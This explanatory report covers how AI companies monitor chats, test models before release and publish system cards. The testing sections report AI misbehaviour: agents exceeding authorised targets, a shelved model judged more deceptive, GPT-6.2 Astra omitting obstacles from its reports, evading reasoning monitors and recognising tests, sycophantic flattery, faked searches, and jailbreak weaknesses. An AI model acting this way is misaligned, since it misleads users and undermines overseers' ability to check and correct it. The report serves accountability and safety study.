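Reviewers also have to be looking for the right harms. While some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, describes a small team of reviewers for users who plan to harm others. For suicidal users, it describes a model trained to direct them to professional help. Doubling that team would not have helped Adam Raine unless OpenAI had also started sending it messages about self-harm.

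In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees read and discussed the messages, so staff shortages cannot explain why the company didn't call the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes that decision to management.

### No duty to tell anyone

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, blames the lack of outside authority. He told Bond that only people who profit from the product examine the companies' safety systems. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot makers have no clear legal duty to report planned violence. By contrast, since a 1976 court ruling, psychotherapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

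Companies move faster when an outside body can compel them. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that in 2023, after a leak of users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored access that spring, but maintained that it had complied with the law. Canadian ministers got new rules for police referrals within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge attack by threatening to impose their own.

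Both changes came after the harm was public, so they show that outside pressure can shorten the decision and remedy delays, not that a reporting duty would have revealed the harm sooner. The absence of a duty better explains notification delays. If no law or contract requires a company to tell the victim, it can keep investigating for as long as it likes. But the absence of a duty can't fully explain what companies look for, since OpenAI was searching for influence campaigns without a legal requirement to do so.

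### The arithmetic of false alarms

Companies have one defence that critics often underestimate. When a danger is very rare, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that over a year a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A filter catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. The rest of the users number 99,999,900, so it flags about 10,000 innocent people. The share of flags that are real is

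90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) = 0.9%.

For every real case it flags, the filter flags about 111 false ones, and it still misses ten people. For half of the flags to be correct, its makers would have to reduce false alarms to 90, or about one in every 1.1 million innocent users.

The result depends heavily on how common the danger is. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would mean 150,000 people among 100 million. The same invented filter would then be right most of the time:

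| | Planned violence | Signs of suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases among 100 million users | 100 | 150,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 135,000 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 93% |

A company therefore cannot use the rarity of mass shootings to explain why nobody read messages about suicide. Those messages are hard to review because so many of the cases are real. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each flagged user and read for 30 hours a week, the company would need about 1,200 reviewers to handle one week's flags. It would have to sort the cases by severity and automate some of the help, as OpenAI tried to do with its alerts to parents.

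For planned violence, the workload in the example is small. At 15 minutes each, 10,090 flags take about 2,500 hours to review, which two full-time reviewers could manage in a year. Real systems may create much more work because they often flag individual messages rather than users. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year and the filter wrongly flags one message in 10,000, it produces 10 million false alarms, and the company needs more than 1,800 reviewers instead of two. The company can reduce that number by grouping flags by account and reviewing accounts with several flags first, though a single message may occasionally be the only warning.

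Human review raises the chance that a flagged case is real. If reviewers recognise 80 of the 90 real cases and dismiss 99% of the 10,000 false ones, they pass on 180 people, and 80 of them (44%) are planning violence. Those figures are optimistic, because it is hard to tell a plan from a fantasy in a transcript. But they show why the chance that a raw flag is real is a poor guide to a case that trained staff have read and still find alarming.

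The false-alarm problem is a good reason not to send every flag to the police. In the example, officers would visit about 10,000 innocent people, including some who were writing novels. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been telling them to get help. The problem also means that an attack by someone the filter missed does not prove that the company was careless.

This defence is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had already read the conversations. OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some staff wanted to refer more, but the legal team argued for users' privacy. With 800 million weekly users, 30 referrals a year is about one for every 27 million users. The company could have doubled that number without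 overwhelming any police force, so privacy was its better argument. That argument weakens as the threat becomes more specific.

False alarms also don't justify skipping measures less drastic than calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking a user's access when the company detects an attempt to plan violence, and a company can also ask a threat specialist for a second opinion. It can show a user in distress a crisis line's phone number, which would take only a few seconds of each person's time if 111 people saw it without needing it.

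## How is an AI product tested before release, and who sees the results?

Reading flagged chats catches a danger only after it has reached somebody, while testing before release lets a company find a fault when it can still change the model, restrict who gets it or keep it back. Developers organise the work differently, but many first choose which harms to test for and which results would stop the release. They then run the tests, let outsiders run theirs, decide whether to release the product, publish a system card and open the product to more people in stages. GPT-6.2 Astra went through most of these steps. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day.

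### Choosing the harms and the stopping point

The company's staff first list what could go wrong and for whom. The same model may be used by a terrorist who wants a weapon, a 14-year-old in distress, and a programmer who gives it control of a company's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, covers harmful requests, users under 18, mental health, false statements, attempts by outsiders to trick the model, and disobedience by the model.

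A company deciding what to test for can easily list only the harms that have already made the news. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test would have been more useful in May. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how its tests related to the model's training. It added that not failing a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

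Before anyone sees a score, the company should write down which result would stop the release, because people who have spent months on a model will be tempted to excuse a bad result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

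GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for hacking, and High both for biology and chemistry and for "AI self-improvement", the ability to help develop better AI. These ratings did not stop the release. OpenAI sets in advance the levels of ability that require extra safeguards, and can release a model that reaches them if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The April 2025 version of its framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

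Developers sometimes judge a new model by comparing it with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions). This saves work, but if the first assessment was wrong, the error carries over to every model the company compares with the earlier one.

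### Measuring dangerous abilities

Testers next find out what the model could do for someone with bad intentions. For this they need a version without the usual safeguards, as in OpenAI's hacking tests.

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, including one with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where human experts had scored 21.6%. SecureBio also asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, and in some cases the model's version outperformed the original.

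Having a model carry out a project tests something closer to the real danger than having it answer exam questions. Neither kind of test shows whether a novice working in a home kitchen could make a virus with the model's advice. Testers can also underestimate a model's ability if they give it poor tools or too few attempts. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance out of the model but chose its own methods.

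OpenAI's system card distinguishes between tests used to decide whether a model has reached a risk level and "additional informational assessments". Readers therefore have to check which kind of test produced a score before drawing conclusions from it.

### Red-teaming and simulated users

Red-teamers then look for jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI had its own staff, outsiders and other AI models attack GPT-6 Astra. It also retried jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

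OpenAI reported that these tests found the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, so it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the change only partly mitigated the weakness, and he credited OpenAI with reporting it plainly. A common mistake at this stage is to block the exact messages the red team used and consider the problem solved, when a slightly different message would still work.

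Testers cannot tell from single messages how a model behaves after hours with someone who is becoming more distressed. To test this, OpenAI uses "adversarial user simulations", in which a program plays a user in a mental health conversation and adapts as the exchange goes on. The company also tests replies to under-18s separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update for two smaller models, lists a further test called MentalHealthBench.

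The value of a simulation depends on how closely its invented user resembles real users, though. A program that writes in tidy paragraphs and stops after 20 messages is a poor substitute for a teenager who, like Adam Raine, keeps coming back for months. Testing a model also does not test the rest of the product built on it. The alerts to parents that failed in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens were part of the product, so even a perfect score for the model's replies would not have revealed that fault.

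Developers test agents on simulated work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 tasks based on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real tasks than one built from invented tasks, but OpenAI's programmers may use an agent very differently from staff at a hospital or a bank.

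Other tests check whether an agent is honest about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. If an agent does not report that a file was missing, for example, the user may rely on figures it could not have calculated properly.

### Testing the safeguards

A chatbot usually has several layers of protection. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers. Testers should switch the layers off one at a time, because otherwise a strong layer will hide the failures of a weak one.

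SecureBio found the most important problem in its assessment when it asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the checks that stop customers from ordering dangerous DNA. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them at the same stage of testing. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request. With the classifiers on, every version refused every request, so ordinary customers would probably never have noticed the weakness. It still mattered because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted researchers.

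| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

OpenAI fixed the fault within a week of hearing about it and before any customer had the model. The model then scored perfectly, but on the same test that had exposed the fault, so the score is weaker evidence of how it handles other dangerous requests. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and the public could not read its account until 15 days after the launch.

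### Who checks from outside?

Outside testing was rare a few years ago. A 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, noted that METR, the best-known independent evaluator, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023, before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since.

Governments now do some of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra for alignment and for how easily people could monitor it. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's review has a section on misaligned behaviour that the institute found. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes published joint reports on tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But much of what the public learns about such tests comes from the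 developer's own system card.

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. After the breach, several developers promised similar arrangements.

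Anthropic began first, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusions on risk but could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

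Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are real weaknesses, and METR lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner. But METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

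METR says that in an earlier exercise, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the four assessors it had chosen in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their agreements with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

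| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so and whether this affected the findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what employees say |
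| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI redacts confidential information first; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

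The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because it would cover a model like the one that led the Hugging Face breach. Transluce can still share those results with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report.

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors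 can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An assessor who read those messages from different teams might have connected the warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow this so that criminals do not learn of a weakness before it is fixed. The delay protects the public if it is short and fixed, but a company could use an open-ended delay to put off bad news until after a launch.

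### The decision and the system card

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether the product is ready. The company's leaders accept or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Because the same leaders are responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, it matters that a stopping point is written in advance.

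The company reports its findings to the public in a system card. A good card includes unwelcome results, as recent ones do. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

The cards have also become very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for those models at 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same models has a change log listing corrections, most of them minor, made two days after publication. Specialists find such a document useful, but a parent or a hospital manager will not read it and depends on someone else to find the relevant page.

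In 2025 some developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, although it had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google replied on 2 April that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It published a short card about three weeks after the launch, which critics said lacked detail. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks.

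Elon Musk's xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called irresponsible and reckless. The researchers worked for competitors, but it was easy to check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and has since published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1.

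That year, OpenAI also published a system card late, weeks after it released the Deep Research tool the card described. It now publishes its main system cards on the day of release, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google and xAI each said that they had tested their models, and nobody has shown otherwise. The harm was that millions of people could use a model while no outsider could see the test results. When a model card comes weeks late, readers also cannot tell whether the company finished testing before the launch or afterwards.

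A system card published on time can still describe rushed tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the newer o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

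Automation is a reasonable justification for shorter testing when the questions are fixed, since a computer can mark thousands of replies in an hour. It is less convincing for red-teaming, where people need time to come up with ideas. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was longer than some o3 testers got but far less than six months.

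### Limited releases and models held back

Companies can also release a model in stages and watch for problems as they widen access. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days are enough to notice a crash or a popular jailbreak, but not a harm that builds up over months. Organisations that use a model for office work may also never have the kind of conversation that causes such a harm.

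OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company first offered that family of models to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, which knew who the partners were. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) 13 days later, on 9 July. Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it began two days later in OpenAI's own tests.

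OpenAI's first well-known staged release was GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The delay did little harm, but the lack of strong evidence of misuse does not show whether the caution was necessary.

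In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. These organisations could use the model to repair their own programs first. Two months later, Anthropic offered a model of this class to everyone. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable's additional safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The test results therefore changed who could use the model and for what.

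In late September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists mostly approved of the decision, with reservations. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. But he noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted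 independent oversight of such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step on a much larger journey" and asked for government-led regulation.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even at a high cost to the company. The score a model needs to pass is less clear. One concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, was whether its reports to users accurately described what it had done. Seven weeks after the news, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have thought GPT-6.2 Astra's other improvements outweighed its fault. If OpenAI published the passing score, outsiders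 could check which explanation is right.

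## Which harms do tests before release miss?

Even a published passing score would reveal little about failures too rare to turn up in a test. Suppose that one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, for instance because a chatbot tells a diabetic user to skip insulin. If testers hold *n* conversations, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. They would need to run about 3 million for a 95% chance. After release, if the public has 100 million conversations a day with the product, the same fault will appear about 100 times a day. That volume is realistic for a popular chatbot, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week.

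### What a clean result proves

Testers who find no failures can still calculate how common failures might be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons reporting operations with no complications use the rule for samples above 30.

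| Test conversations, all clean | Chance of having seen a one-in-a-million fault | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The rule holds only if the test conversations resemble a random sample of real use. Ten thousand questions from office workers are a poor guide to what a 14-year-old will type late at night. The testers also have to recognise failures. If their automatic grader catches only half of the bad answers, they need 6 million conversations instead of 3 million.

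Red-teamers look for the messages most likely to cause a failure, so in an afternoon they may find a one-in-a-million fault that a random sample of conversations would probably miss. But somebody has to think of the fault first, and a successful attack does not show how often ordinary users will run into it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, not just whether it did so once, because a prompt that a model refuses 999 times may work on the thousandth. They found that the risk from the worst prompts grows predictably with the size of the sample, so they could estimate the risk in larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of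 the misuse cases. That is useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the later ones.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count the bad replies. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

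Some errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product. Engineers can reduce these differences.

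The simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur nearly 500 times daily. OpenAI's sample also leaves out chats from people who don't let it use their data to improve its models, and everyone's "temporary" chats. Users may choose those settings for the subjects that embarrass or frighten them most, so the sample may underrepresent the most dangerous conversations.

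Outside testers usually have no access to such logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough to tell a common fault from a rare one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can also miss a fault that affects nearly everyone. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT "sycophantic", meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

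During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tried it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

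Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual "offline" tests, in which the model answers prepared questions without users. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the new version. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the *Khaleej Times*.

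Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, told OpenAI that this one felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

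The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, less than the week Dai and colleagues give.

But the version OpenAI went back to had a similar fault. According to the Khaleej Times, it was an update from late March, and Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days but took more than three months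 to remedy the wider problem, introducing a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

### A missing test or an overruled warning?

OpenAI's explanation focuses on the missing test. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told *The New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team discussed it but the formal review did not record it, OpenAI also had a problem with how warnings reached decision-makers.

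A sycophancy test would have given the doubters a score to weigh against the usage figures. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But a bad score helps only if it can stop a launch, and at the time OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

The A/B result was also a poor reason to overrule the testers. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked whether users approved of it. A flattering model would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was not independent evidence that the update was safe.

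The decision to overrule the testers was therefore the more serious mistake. Although a company cannot have a test ready for every fault, it can delay a routine update for a week when experienced staff feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what.

OpenAI promised changes that address both failures. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some models first with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which suggests that bad behaviour can now stop a launch, at least for a major model.

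### Harms that take months, and uses nobody tested

Some harms develop too slowly for a short trial. For a study that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. The chatbot's humanlike voice made no difference to people's well-being. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to the Khaleej Times. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

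OpenAI's simulation cannot reveal slow harms either. It replaces one reply in an old conversation, so it does not show how a person and a chatbot influence each other over the following weeks. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but several turns are still very different from months of daily use.

Safeguards can also weaken within a single long conversation, as OpenAI conceded on the day the Raines sued. But a long conversation would be risky even if the safeguard stayed equally strong. If it works in 99.9% of replies, and each reply is an independent risk, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 replies is

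1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A test of single replies would rate that safeguard as nearly perfect.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. That month, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford University laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. But the laboratory's director, Nina Vasan, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

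Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations. A user might mention wanting to die on Monday and ask an apparently innocent question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious risks. OpenAI also trained the model to notice such signs within one conversation. In its own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm but by only 16% in cases of harm to others.

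A company can miss a harm because people use its product in a way it did not expect. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. Yet some of its staff had worried about this since 2020, when lonely users were becoming attached to Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told *The New York Times* that some harm to users was foreseeable and had been foreseen.

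There was also public evidence that people were using ChatGPT in these ways. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone following the forum systematically could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. OpenAI had enough information to write a test for these uses well before April 2025.

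OpenAI was still working on better measures of mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It then created two new sets of tests, one for mental health and one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reported that the model's 15 August version gave acceptable replies in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases. The 3 October version scored 93% and 98%.

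OpenAI cautions that these error rates do not represent average use, so most ordinary conversations in August did not contain such errors. But people used the weaker version for about seven weeks. OpenAI has since added both subjects to its standard safety tests for new models.

### Changes after the test

After testing a product, a company may change the model's standing instructions, connect new tools or release a small update without a new system card. The April 2025 update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

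Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and its successor. New instructions and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this. Either way, a test result from launch day can soon be out of date, and a company that tests only when it launches a new model will not notice the change.

Models can also often recognise a test and may behave better in it than they would with the public.

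### How companies find problems after release

Automatic filters that screen messages after release check only for the harms their makers chose, and they must do so almost instantly. Reviewing stored logs takes longer but can reveal patterns spread over many conversations. Sidhu and colleagues note that storing conversations also raises privacy concerns.

Developers can also use log reviews to check the original tests. After a launch, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with its forecast, which is how it found the 21-fold error. Other developers could do the same and publish the comparison, so outsiders would know how far to trust the next forecast.

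Automatic monitoring has been less reliable for AI than for other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software.

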